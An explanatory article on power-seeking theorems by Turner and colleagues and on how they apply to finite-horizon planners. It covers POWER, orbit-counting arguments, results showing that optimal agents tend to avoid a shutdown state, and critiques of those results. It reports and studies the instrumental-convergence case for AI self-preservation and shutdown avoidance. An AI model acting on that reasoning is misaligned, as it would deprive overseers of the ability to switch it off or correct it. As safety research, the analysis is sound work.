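# Power-seeking theorems and planners that minimize a fixed cost over a finite horizon

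## Cost-minimizing planners and the question of shutdown

In control engineering and artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that uses a model of the world to compare possible courses of action and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. Such planners steer trucks, move robot arms and run chemical plants. Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that choose optimally. The best known, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), show roughly that most objectives an agent could have make it best to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Those theorems cover many objectives and an endless future, whereas a planner has one objective, usually the total cost over a limited number of steps. Whether resisting shutdown would lower such a planner's predicted cost depends on how it counts cost, how far ahead it plans, and what cost it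 assigns to being off.

### States, actions and costs

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the state of a system as a minimal set of variables that, together with the future inputs, determines how the system will develop, regardless of what happened earlier. The modeller chooses which variables to include. Position, orientation and velocity may be enough for a car navigating a city, but the state of a racing car must also include its tyres and suspension. An action is an input the planner can choose, such as a braking force.

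A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a numerical score for what happens. The probabilities don't depend on any earlier history. Control engineers usually call the score a cost and try to keep it low, while researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the consequences of its own actions, usually call it a reward and try to make it high. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the example of a mobile robot approaching a docking station. At each step its reward is minus a weighted sum of the squares of its distance from the dock, its speed and its acceleration. Without the minus sign, the same expression is a cost. Maximizing expected total reward is therefore the same problem as minimizing expected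 total cost, so a theorem about "most reward functions" is also a theorem about most cost functions.

In the theorems, the number depends only on the state. Engineers often penalize actions too (for fuel use, wear or abrupt steering), but a state's cost can include that penalty if the state records the last action. So we can write c(s) for the cost of being in state s.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, whereas a plan is only a list of actions to take from the present state onwards.

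### How a finite-horizon planner chooses

The horizon H is the number of future steps over which the planner adds up cost. Starting from the present state s₀, it looks for the sequence of H actions that minimizes

c(s₁) + c(s₂) + … + c(s_H)

where s₁ to s_H are the states that the model predicts. Most planners of this type run in a loop that engineers call model predictive control, or receding-horizon control:

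1. Measure or estimate the present state.
2. Take a candidate sequence of H actions and run the model forward to predict the states it leads to.
3. Add up the predicted costs, do the same for other candidates, and keep the cheapest sequence.
4. Carry out only the first action of that sequence.
5. Measure again and plan afresh, with the window of H steps moved on by one.

The planner discards all but the first action so that it can use new measurements when it plans again. According to Gammelli and colleagues, the method took hold in the chemical industry in the 1970s because chemical processes are slow enough to leave time for the computation and have temperature limits that an optimizer can treat as hard constraints. Robots now run the same loop tens or hundreds of times a second.

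Trying every sequence is rarely practical. Dynamic programming avoids this by working backwards. It finds the lowest-cost last step from every state, uses those results to find the lowest-cost last two steps, and so on. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to get from point a to point h on a small grid. With three or four steps available, the best route costs 19. With five, a longer route with smaller step costs brings the total down to 18. The two routes diverge at point e. With one or two steps left, the best move from e is straight to h, at a cost of 8; with three or more left, a detour costs 7. The best action in the same state can therefore change with the number of steps remaining, so an optimal policy for a finite horizon generally depends on both state and time.

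The sum leaves out everything that happens after step H. A car with too short a horizon may brake too late, because the collision is still beyond the horizon when braking could prevent it. The usual remedy is a terminal cost, an extra term V(s_H) that estimates the cost still to come after the planned steps. Lee shows its effect in a one-variable system. Suppose a deviation doubles at every step unless the controller pushes against it, and the planner looks one step ahead but counts only the present deviation and the effort of pushing. The planner minimizes this cost by not pushing, and it makes the same choice at every replanning, so the deviation grows without limit. By Lee's formula, adding a terminal cost on the next deviation, weighted three times as heavily as effort, makes the same one-step planner halve the deviation each time.

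A terminal cost can also be learned. In *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) controlled a simulated truck in highway traffic using a planner with a three-step horizon and a terminal cost taken from a neural network trained beforehand by reinforcement learning. This combination had no collisions and the lowest cost of any configuration they compared, including planning with a terminal cost of zero. They also point out that if the terminal cost equals the true minimum cost of everything after the cut-off, and no constraints apply after that point, planning one step ahead gives the same choices as planning over an unlimited future. A small H is therefore evidence of short-sightedness only when one also knows what the terminal cost contains.

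The term "finite horizon" has a second ambiguity. In the loop above, the window moves with the clock, so a planner with H = 10 always looks ten steps ahead and never reaches the end of that window, even if it runs for a year. In a ten-step task with a fixed deadline, nine steps remain after the first action, then eight, and eventually none. Lee treats these as different control problems. H also doesn't specify a length of time, because a step may last a hundredth of a second or a day.

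### Sum, final state and long-run average

Discussions of what an agent "minimizes" tend to confuse three objectives. The first is the total cost over H steps, which *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls the natural objective for a controller with a fixed number of steps. The second is the cost of the state at step H alone, which is the objective of a planner with a terminal cost and no running cost. The third is the long-run average cost, which is the limit of the total cost divided by the number of steps as the number of steps goes to infinity.

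They can disagree completely. Suppose H = 4 and a planner has three courses of action open to it, with these invented costs:

| Course | Costs at steps 1 to 4 | Cost at every later step | Sum over 4 steps | Cost at step 4 only | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

The sum favours A, the final state favours B and the average favours C. What happens in the first four steps, or even the first four million, does not affect the average in the last column. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) states that "transient effects vanish" under the average criterion. A policy that does best by this criterion is called average-optimal, and some of Turner and colleagues' results about shutdown concern average-optimal policies specifically.

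### Discounting is not a cut-off

The other common way to make the future count for less is a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the cost at step t by γ to the power t and adds up the results over an unlimited future. With γ = 0.9, a cost ten steps away has about 35% of its full weight, and a cost fifty steps away has about 0.5%. These weights shrink but never reach zero, whereas a hard cut-off gives every step up to H full weight and every later step none.

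An agent with γ = 0.9 is comparable to a planner with H = 10 when costs are small and steady, because its weights add up to 10. The comparison fails for large costs. A cost of 1,000 at step 30 still adds about 42 to the discounted total, which may well be enough to change the decision, but a cut-off at H = 10 excludes it entirely. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) interprets the discounted total as the expected total for a process that has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, like a robot that may break down. On that interpretation, a discounted agent has a finite but uncertain horizon, and any given later step might still happen.

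A standard illustration comes from *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore. An agent has three actions to choose from, and the figures are rewards, so larger is better. One action leads after two steps to a reward of 2 at every step, another leads after five steps to a reward of 10, and the last leads after six steps to a reward of 11. Over a horizon of five steps the totals are 6, 0 and 0, and the small, quick reward wins. With γ = 0.9 and no cut-off the values are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the reward of 10 wins. By long-run average the reward of 11 wins. The choice is also quite sensitive to H: on the same figures, the reward of 10 overtakes the reward of 2 at a horizon of six steps, and the reward of 11 takes the lead from seventeen steps on. (The survey names the reward of 10 as the winner at 1,000 steps. That looks like a slip, since the totals there are 9,950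 and 10,934.)

Some planners use both a finite horizon and a discount. The truck planner of Hamze and colleagues plans three steps ahead and discounts both the costs within those steps and the terminal cost, though they note that classical model predictive control has no discount.

### The off state and instrumental convergence

Shutdown is one more state in this framework, and the agent cannot leave it because every action taken there leads back to it. A planner can take shutdown into account only if its model includes this state and predicts which actions lead to it. If the model has no variable for whether the agent is on or off, the planner cannot distinguish a plan that ends in shutdown from one that does not.

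The off state also needs a cost, c(off), and the objective determines how much it affects a plan's score. If the model predicts shutdown at step k, a planner that sums costs over H steps counts c(off) at every step from k to H. A planner that scores only the final state counts it once. If the planner uses the long-run average, the score is c(off), regardless of what happened before shutdown. In practice, leaving the off state out of the cost function usually gives it a cost of zero. Zero is the best possible score when costs are never negative, as with the docking robot, and the worst possible score when rewards are never negative.

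The suspicion that capable agents would avoid being shut down is older than the power-seeking theorems. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its usual wording. According to the thesis, attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them as means, even if they don't value them for themselves. Bostrom's leading example is self-preservation, but his argument for it assumes a final goal that extends "some way into the future",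 a condition that matters a good deal for planners with a finite horizon.

### Four positions

Researchers disagree about what follows for a particular machine, and four positions cover most of the ground.

- Most objectives favour staying on. Turner and colleagues hold this, as a theorem about optimal policies in environments with certain symmetries.
- A count over objectives says nothing about the one cost that a given planner has. The philosophers Gallow and Thorstad come closest to this view; Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes Gallow as doubting that power is among the convergent goals, and Thorstad as denying that the theorems establish what their authors take them to establish.
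- One fixed objective is enough, with no count needed, because almost any task goes undone once the agent is off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, makes the case with a machine whose goal is to play good chess, and Stuart Russell with a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.
- Short horizons and well-designed costs remove the incentive. Yann LeCun, who has proposed an architecture that plans against costs its designers build in, is the best-known advocate of the part about design.

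## The theorems about optimal policies

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, Turner and colleagues presented the first formal theory of when this is true for optimal agents. They hold the environment fixed and ask which actions are best as the reward function varies. They use rewards instead of costs.

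### An environment with eight states

The paper's running example is small enough to check by hand. From a starting state, the agent can go left, go right or switch off. Going left leads to a corridor, L, and from there to two rooms, L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it must move to L1 at the next step. Going right leads to a corridor, R, and from there to rooms R1 and R2, and the agent can stay in either room. It can't go back to a corridor or to the start. Switching off leads to the state Off, which leads only to itself. (The paper uses arrow symbols instead of these labels.) The two sides differ only in that the agent can stay in R2 but not in L2.

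### Visit distributions and POWER

To say what "options" an agent has, Turner and colleagues use visit distributions. A visit distribution lists, for one policy and one present state, the discounted number of times the agent will be in each state:

f(s′) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s′ at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in L1 has a visit distribution of 10 at L1 and zero everywhere else. If it alternates between L1 and L2, the entries are 5.26 and 4.74. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ). The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of each state's entry times its reward.

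The options at a state are then the visit distributions available from it. Off has one option, L1 has two (stay, or alternate with L2), and R1 has three (stay, alternate with R2, or move to R2 and stay there). Alternating between R1 and R2 is never strictly better than settling in whichever room has the higher reward, so it is called dominated and is left out of most of the theory. Alternating between L1 and L2 can be strictly best, because it is the only way to keep collecting a high reward at L2.

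POWER, which the authors write in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word, measures how well an agent can do from a state on average over many possible objectives:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total the agent can get from s under R, and E is the average over the distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front cancels the growth of discounted totals as γ approaches 1. The result is an average reward per step, counted from the next step onwards.

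Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in Off receives the same draw forever, so the POWER of Off is 1/2. An agent in R1 can settle in the better of two rooms, so the POWER of R1 is 2/3, the expected larger of two uniform draws, at every discount rate. An agent in L1 gets the reward of the better room at every odd step and of L1 at every even one, so the POWER of L1 is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0 and falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1. R1 is the best connected of these three states, though not of all eight. The starting state, with every room and Off still available, has a POWER of at least 4/5 as γ approaches 1.

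POWER can also rise with γ. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the theory, Turner gives the example of an agent that can take candy now, or wait one step and then choose between chocolate and a hug, each of which lasts forever, as does the candy. When γ is near 0, the agent in effect picks the better of "candy" and "wait", so its POWER at the start is 2/3 and waiting is optimal for half of reward functions drawn from a uniform distribution. When γ is near 1, only the final state matters, so POWER is 3/4 and waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because it leads to two of the three final states.

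All these figures depend on the uniform distribution. If the reward is certain to be only at Off, then Off has the greatest POWER. To claim that Off "has less POWER" than R1, we must therefore either single out one distribution or find a way to describe all distributions at once.

### "Most" as a count of permutations

Turner and colleagues took the second approach. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all functions you can get by rearranging its values among the states. If there are eight states with eight different values, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. A probability distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, made by relabelling the states in the same way. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, relabelling changes nothing, so the orbit has a single member.

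In the paper's sense, an inequality f₁ ≥ f₂ holds "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members have f₁ > f₂ as have f₁ < f₂. The paper compares this to a vote in which members with f₁ = f₂ abstain, and a drawn vote is enough. Under a further condition, the paper also proves that the reverse inequality does not hold for most reward functions, which means that in at least one orbit the members with f₁ > f₂ outnumber those with f₁ < f₂.

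The eight-state example shows both cases. A reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the others gives an orbit of eight reward functions. Going left is better for the three with the reward in L, L1 or L2, and going right is better for the three with the reward in R, R1 or R2, so the two directions tie. Neither has an advantage for the remaining two, which have the reward at the start or at Off. If two states each have a reward of 1 instead, the orbit has 28 reward functions. With γ = 0.9, right is better for 13 of them, left is better for 11, and the two are equal for 4.

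Right is strictly better in at least as many arrangements as left, and the reason is the core of every proof in the paper. Swapping the rewards of L and R, of L1 and R1, and of L2 and R2 turns any arrangement that makes left strictly better into one that makes right strictly better, because the agent can now do on the right, for the same reward, whatever it could do on the left. Different arrangements stay different after the swap, so the count for right is at least as large. The extra majority comes from cases like the arrangement with rewards in L2 and R2, which the swap leaves unchanged. Right is better there because the agent can stay in R2 but can visit L2 only every other step.

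In the paper's terms, the right side "contains a copy" of the left. A set A of visit distributions contains a copy of a set B if some swap of states that undoes itself when repeated turns every member of B into a member of A.

### What holds at every discount rate

Two results hold however much the agent cares about the future. By Proposition 6.6, if the options at state s contain a copy of the undominated options at s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions over rewards. By Proposition 6.9, if everything that can follow action a contains a copy of everything that can follow a′, then a tends to lead to more POWER, provided the agent can't return to its present state after a′. Action a also tends to be optimal, provided the states beyond both actions are reachable only by taking one of them (or an equivalent action) now. Going right from the start meets all these conditions,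 so the conclusion is the same at γ = 0.3 as at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0 the two directions are optimal equally often, since the agent then compares only the two corridors.

The paper gives the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase removes options, so the paper suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it immediately. This leaves open whether the vase is still whole at the end.

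This generality requires what the paper calls "hard-to-satisfy environmental symmetries". When γ is below 1, the timing of every visit affects the total, so the copy has to match step for step. One more square of corridor on the right would break the match. Even in this example, Proposition 6.9 doesn't cover switching off at the start. Switching off takes the agent to its permanent state in one step, while every room where it could settle is two steps away, so nothing on the right is a copy of switching off, and the conclusion about shutdown needs a different theorem.

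The appendix contains a further result about discounting that matters for designed costs. Given any reward function R and discount rate γ between 0 and 1, one can construct a reward function R′ with exactly the same optimal policies at another rate γ′ in that range:

R′(s) = V*(s, γ) − γ′ · (the expected V*(s′, γ) after the best action)

The new reward function includes the old agent's long-term prospects in each state's reward, much as engineers add a terminal cost to a short planning window. Any pattern of behaviour that is optimal at a high discount rate can therefore also be optimal at a low one under a different reward function, so ruling it out requires knowing both the discount rate and the reward function.

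### Shutdown and the long-run average

To analyze shutdown, Turner and colleagues compare where an agent can end up and ignore how it gets there. A recurrent state distribution is the share of time that a policy spends in each state in the long run. From the example's starting state, six are possible: always L1, half L1 and half L2, always Off, always R1, always R2, and half R1 and half R2. An average-optimal policy produces the one with the highest average reward.

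Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run outcomes. If one set contains a copy of the other, and the remaining undominated outcomes have no states in common with either, then for most reward functions average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. Turner's blog post gives an example from tic-tac-toe, with rewards drawn independently for each final board. In one position, five moves end the game immediately and a sixth can lead to five other final boards. If the agent cares enough about the future, the sixth move has a 50% probability of being optimal, and each of the others has a 10% probability.

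Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent can remain. If the agent could settle in at least one other state instead, average-optimal policies tend to end up elsewhere. The tendency is strict if there is a third such state. In the orbit with a reward of 1 in one state, Off is best for one member and another state is best for four (L1, L2, R1 and R2). The other three members are ties because their reward is at the start or in a corridor, where the agent never spends a lasting share of its time.

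Applying the corollary to shutdown takes one more step, because the corollary concerns where agents stay, not what they pass through. A robot may well stop in the middle of a room for a moment even if it tends not to remain there for ever. But an agent that enters Off cannot leave, so a policy that does not end in Off must never enter it.

All of this depends on using the long-run average. Take the eight-state example with a cost of 0 at Off, 11 in each corridor and 1 everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, switching off has the lowest discounted total cost. Swap the costs of Off and R2, so that Off costs 1 per step and R2 costs nothing. Switching off still has the lower total, 9 compared with 9.9 for going through the corridor to R2, so the swap doesn't reverse the preference as the argument requires. Going to R2 has the lower total only when γ exceeds 10/11. If the corridor cost were 1,000, γ would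 have to exceed 0.999. The corridor cost, however large, doesn't affect the long-run average, so under that criterion the swap always reverses the preference.

Describing the theorems as being about "discount rates near one" therefore roughly fits the shutdown result but doesn't fit Propositions 6.6 and 6.9. Even for shutdown, the description needs care. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. For the probability that an action is optimal, the paper leaves the corresponding link between the average case and γ ≈ 1 to future work. A strict difference in long-run average does carry over to rates close enough to 1, but how close depends on the costs, as the corridor shows.

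Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ ≈ 1 agents would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, which is the claim people most often associate with power-seeking. The claim is hard even to state in their formalism. In a review posted under Turner's blog post, John Wentworth objected that a Markov decision process treats the whole world as a single state, with no parts that could count as resources and no easy way to describe agents competing for them. Turner agreed.

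| Result | Conclusion, for most reward functions | Discount rate | What the environment must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | A state with more options has more POWER | Any, from 0 to 1 | Its options contain an exact copy of the other state's undominated options |
| Proposition 6.9 | An action that keeps more options open leads to more POWER and is optimal | Any, from 0 to 1 | An exact copy of everything that follows the other action, plus limits on returning and on other routes |
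| Proposition 6.12 | A state with more long-run outcomes has more POWER | γ = 1 | A copy of the other state's undominated long-run outcomes |
| Theorem 6.13 | Policies end up in the larger set of long-run outcomes | Long-run average only | A copy of the smaller set, with no overlap between these sets and the remaining undominated outcomes |
| Corollary 6.14 | Policies do not end up in any one given state, such as Off | Long-run average only | At least one other state in which the agent can settle |
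| Conjecture | Policies accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents | γ near 1 | Not specified, and not proved |

The paper's best-known application is Pac-Man. The paper keeps the rules of the game but discards its score, allowing any reward function over screens. In its example, a ghost kills the player if it goes left, and the game then stays on a "game over" screen showing the final position. If the player goes in another direction, it can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. By Corollary 6.14, average-optimal policies tend not to go left, even though most of these reward functions look nothing like the real score.

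The "game over" screen records the final position, so a later death elsewhere is a different final state. For most reward functions, the corollary rules out only this particular death. The same question comes up for a machine with an off switch. Suppose a robot can stop in any of ten places, someone can switch it off in any of them, and the model has a separate off state for each place. Swapping "on" and "off" in every place then maps the two groups of outcomes onto each other, so the groups are the same size. With uniformly distributed rewards, exactly half of all reward functions favour being off somewhere. Turner's blog post says explicitly that the claim that most agents would not agree to deactivation is for models that represent deactivation by a single state. Many models do, but the result depends on this modelling choice.

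### What the results mean for one reward function

Turner and colleagues write that their results apply "to individual reward functions" and do not depend on uncertainty about the agent's objective. This is true but easy to misread. A known reward function is a distribution with all its probability on one point, so the theorems apply to its orbit, and their conclusion is a count of the function's permutations.

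An average-optimal agent whose reward function is 1 at Off and 0 elsewhere switches itself off. Corollary 6.14 still holds for this reward function, because four of its permutations favour staying on and only one, the agent's actual reward function, favours Off.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) paraphrases the shutdown result by saying that it takes "a very particular reward function" to encourage an agent to shut down. Such a function is rare within its orbit, but it can look ordinary. If costs are never negative, only the off state costs zero, and every way of staying on has a positive average cost, then Off is the best state to end up in, and an engineer could write that function by accident. Critics such as Thorstad mainly dispute whether a count of permutations is evidence about an agent whose objective is already known.

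The paper concedes part of this. Its definition of "most" gives every permutation equal weight, and it notes that designers may be more likely to write down some permutations than others. It argues that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking wherever the conditions hold. But we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good objective. The paper replies that it may still be hard to find the permutations that don't reward harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a judgement about design that no theorem in the paper supports.

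### Limits and counterexamples

The theorems cover exactly optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. The authors note that most real tasks are only partly observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They expect the main conclusions to generalize, but say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

Random events cause a less obvious difficulty, because a copy has to match in every probability. The paper acknowledges that irregular randomness can make this hard. A critic in an online discussion of the paper gave a stronger example from Pac-Man. If one ghost always moves at random, no policy can guarantee any particular final screen. The player then has no single state in which it can be sure to settle, so Corollary 6.14 doesn't apply, although it may still be true that a living player can do more.

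It is also not true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER. An appendix to the paper describes an agent that can go north, to a state with three long-run outcomes open to it, or north-east, to a state with only two of the same three. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and north-east to 2/3. But north-east is optimal with a probability of 2/3, because going north is a detour for the two shared outcomes. POWER is an average over reward functions of how well the agent can do, so it can be higher for an action that is optimal less often. Tarsney later reached the related conclusion, in a different formal framework, that power is a convergent goal to some extent but an agent's options can't always be ranked by it, which may limit what the claim predicts.

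The same critic proposed an example with a one-way street. A car can stop for ever at any of five points or drive on to the next, but it can't reverse. The last point counts as shutdown. Under the long-run average with uniform rewards, staying at the first point keeps a POWER of 5/6, and driving on reduces it to 4/5. Yet driving on is optimal for four fifths of reward functions, because the point with the highest reward is probably ahead. At the second and third points, driving on is optimal for smaller majorities of reward functions. So at most points, the action that is optimal for most of them reduces POWER and brings the car nearer to shutdown.

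Turner replied that the theorem about final outcomes still holds. He was right, because the last point is the best place to stop for only one reward function in five, and the other four in five never reach it. The result about single actions doesn't apply to the example, because it requires the two actions to lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, as at a fork in the road. On this street, every outcome available after driving on was also available before. Turner conceded in the same exchange that the paper needed to explain this condition better. Resisting shutdown often meets the condition, because nothing that is possible while the machine is on remains possible once it is off, but gathering options for their own sake usually doesn't.

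Turner's assessment of the results has changed a good deal. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the paper as a chapter but goes further, suggesting that an agent "would very probably resist correction" because most goals conflict with human ones. In May 2023 Turner added a note to the blog post, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, where they shape a policy during training and need not become its goal. That criticism applies less to a planner, which does compare its plans by the cost function it is given. Optimality is still a strong assumption, however, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) sought to replace it with a weaker condition, retargetability, which roughly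 means that permuting a system's objective can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

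## The extension to agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument also applies to agents that are not optimal. The argument still requires that changing an agent's objective can change what it chooses.

The definitions are very general. A decision procedure takes a set of outcomes X and a parameter θ and returns p(X | θ), the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in X. The parameter is usually a utility function, which gives each outcome a number (higher is better), but it can be anything whose parts can be permuted. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* groups the result with others that build on the 2021 model. This grouping is fair with respect to the counting of orbits, but the main theorem doesn't need a Markov decision process, or even a notion of time.

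### Three endings for Pac-Man

Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways. The ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and finishes with a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. The table shows what four kinds of agent do in each case.

| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Maximizer picks | Minimizer picks | Boltzmann agent's chance of picking ghost | Satisficer's chance of picking ghost |
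|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | ghost | apple | 99.3% | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | ghost | cherry | 99.3% | 50% |
| 5, 10, 0 | cherry | apple | 0.7% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | apple | cherry | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | cherry | ghost | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 0, 5, 10 | apple | ghost | under 0.01% | 0% |

The maximizer picks the ghost in two cases and a fruit in four. When the utilities of ghost, cherry and apple are 10, 5, 0, swapping ghost and cherry gives 5, 10, 0, and swapping ghost and apple gives 0, 5, 10. The same two swaps turn 10, 0, 5 into 0, 10, 5 and 5, 0, 10. So each objective that favours the ghost turns into two that favour a fruit, and all four are different.

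### Simple and n-fold retargetability

Let A be the small set of outcomes (here, the ghost) and B the large one (the two fruits). A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ of the parameter θ reverses every preference for A, so that p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ) whenever p(A | θ) > p(B | θ). Therefore, as in the 2021 proofs, at least as many members of every orbit favour B as favour A.

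The stronger property is n-fold retargetability. For each orbit, there must be n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions whenever θ favours A:

1. Each permuted parameter φᵢθ favours B.
2. Each φᵢθ is in Θ, the set of parameters under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even when they start from different members of the orbit that favour A.

Under these conditions, at least n times as many members of every orbit favour B as favour A (Theorem 3.6). To prove this, suppose a members of an orbit favour A and b favour B. Applying φ₁ to the first group gives a members that favour B, applying φ₂ gives another a, and so on up to φₙ. Condition 3 rules out overlaps, so b is at least n · a. If the orbit has N members, then (n + 1) · a is at most N, so at most 1/(n + 1) of the orbit favours A. The remaining n/(n + 1) or more either favour B or are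 indifferent. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, so at least two thirds of the orbit favour B or are indifferent.

Turner and Tadepalli show that the third condition matters by constructing an artificial procedure that favours the ghost for three of six arrangements. In each of these, swapping the ghost with either fruit makes the procedure favour fruit, so it seems to be twofold retargetable. But the six swaps produce only three different arrangements, each twice, so the procedure favours fruit for three arrangements and the ghost for the other three.

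Condition 2 matters most for objectives that someone has designed. Suppose the designers of a Pac-Man agent only consider utility functions that give the ghost 10. Then Θ contains (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5), and both swaps produce utility functions outside Θ. The agent picks the ghost under every objective in Θ. Similarly, if designers always give the off state the lowest cost, the swap that would favour staying on produces a cost function they would never use, so the theorem doesn't apply.

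### Which procedures the result covers

Proposition A.11 applies the theorem to a list of decision rules:

- An optimal agent picks an option with the highest expected utility. If several tie, it may choose among them at random.
- A utility minimizer picks an option with the lowest.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the option's expected utility and T, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. The table uses T = 1.
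- A best-of-k agent draws k options at random and takes the best of them.
- A satisficer picks at random among the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold, which is 3 in the table.
- A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the options, for example the best tenth.

For all of these, if B contains n copies of A, then at least n times as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A. This requires that the copies do not interfere with one another and that the swaps that create them leave the whole set of options unchanged.

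The satisficer shows how weak "favour" can be. It prefers fruit in only two of the six arrangements and is indifferent in the other four, but the theorem still holds because it never favours the ghost. (A caption in the paper gives the strict share as two thirds for all four kinds of agent in the table, but for the satisficer it is one third.) The result for quantilizers assumes that every option has equal starting weight. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that it extends to some unequal weightings, provided every option in B has at least as much weight as any option in A. A quantilizer that gives most of its weight to ordinary, harmless options would not meet even that condition.

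Theorem A.13 extends the result well beyond the listed rules, to any procedure whose probability of choosing an option depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. The options' labels don't affect its choice, so if the cherry and the ghost swap utilities, the procedure is as likely to pick the cherry as it was to pick the ghost. Making the agent less ambitious, or mixing several rules at random, therefore doesn't remove the tendency.

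The result still applies when an agent's designers write its objective as a cost to minimize, because minimizing u is the same as maximizing −u. In the table, the minimizer picks the ghost only in the two rows where the ghost has a value of 0.

If we average each column of the table over the six arrangements, the chance of picking the ghost is exactly one third for all four agents. The same is true of a best-of-two agent, and of an agent that ignores utility and picks an ending at random. Any procedure that depends only on utilities and always picks something must give this average, because over the whole orbit it treats the three endings alike. The majority for fruit comes entirely from there being two fruits and one ghost. This makes the result very general, but it also means we can learn nothing from it about how an agent reasons.

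Having more options after surviving is not always enough to make survival the more common choice, though. Suppose a surviving player can choose only between two gambles, instead of choosing a fruit: a 70% chance of the cherry and 30% of the apple, or the reverse. Dying still gives the ghost for certain, but neither way of surviving now has a certain outcome. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0, a maximizer picks the ghost in four of the six arrangements. When the ghost is worth 9, for instance, the better gamble has an expected utility of only 7. Similarly, if a machine's shutdown has a certain outcome but staying on does not, a maximizer can prefer shutdown in most arrangements.

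For Markov decision processes, an appendix strengthens the 2021 result about shutdown. In the eight-state example, an average-optimal agent can settle in Off or in any of three rooms, so n, the ratio of other states to off states, is 3. At least three quarters of the reward functions in every orbit therefore make it optimal to avoid Off, up from at least half in the earlier proof. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that for Pac-Man as few as one reward function in a million may make immediate death optimal. The proof requires n to be a whole number, so with ten off states and 25 other states to settle in, n is 2 and the guarantee is two thirds. They conjecture that the result also holds for fractional ratios, but haven't proved it.

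### A planner with a horizon of 1,000 steps

The longest worked example in the paper is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent would leave the first room if its objective could assign any number to any game screen. The agent acts for 1,000 steps, and only the final screen counts.

The paper divides the screens that the agent could end on into those it can reach only by leaving the first room and those it can reach without leaving. The first group is far larger, since leaving gives access to more places, more combinations of items and more possible scores. Let n be the ratio of the first group's size to the second's, rounded down. The first group then contains n copies of the second, so for a maximizer, at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit favours ending on a screen that requires leaving,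 or is indifferent. The paper doesn't count the screens, but if there were 50 in the smaller group and 5,000 in the larger, the share would be at least 99%.

An agent might also leave, return and finish on a screen it could have reached without leaving. The appendix shows that such cases can only increase the probability that the agent leaves.

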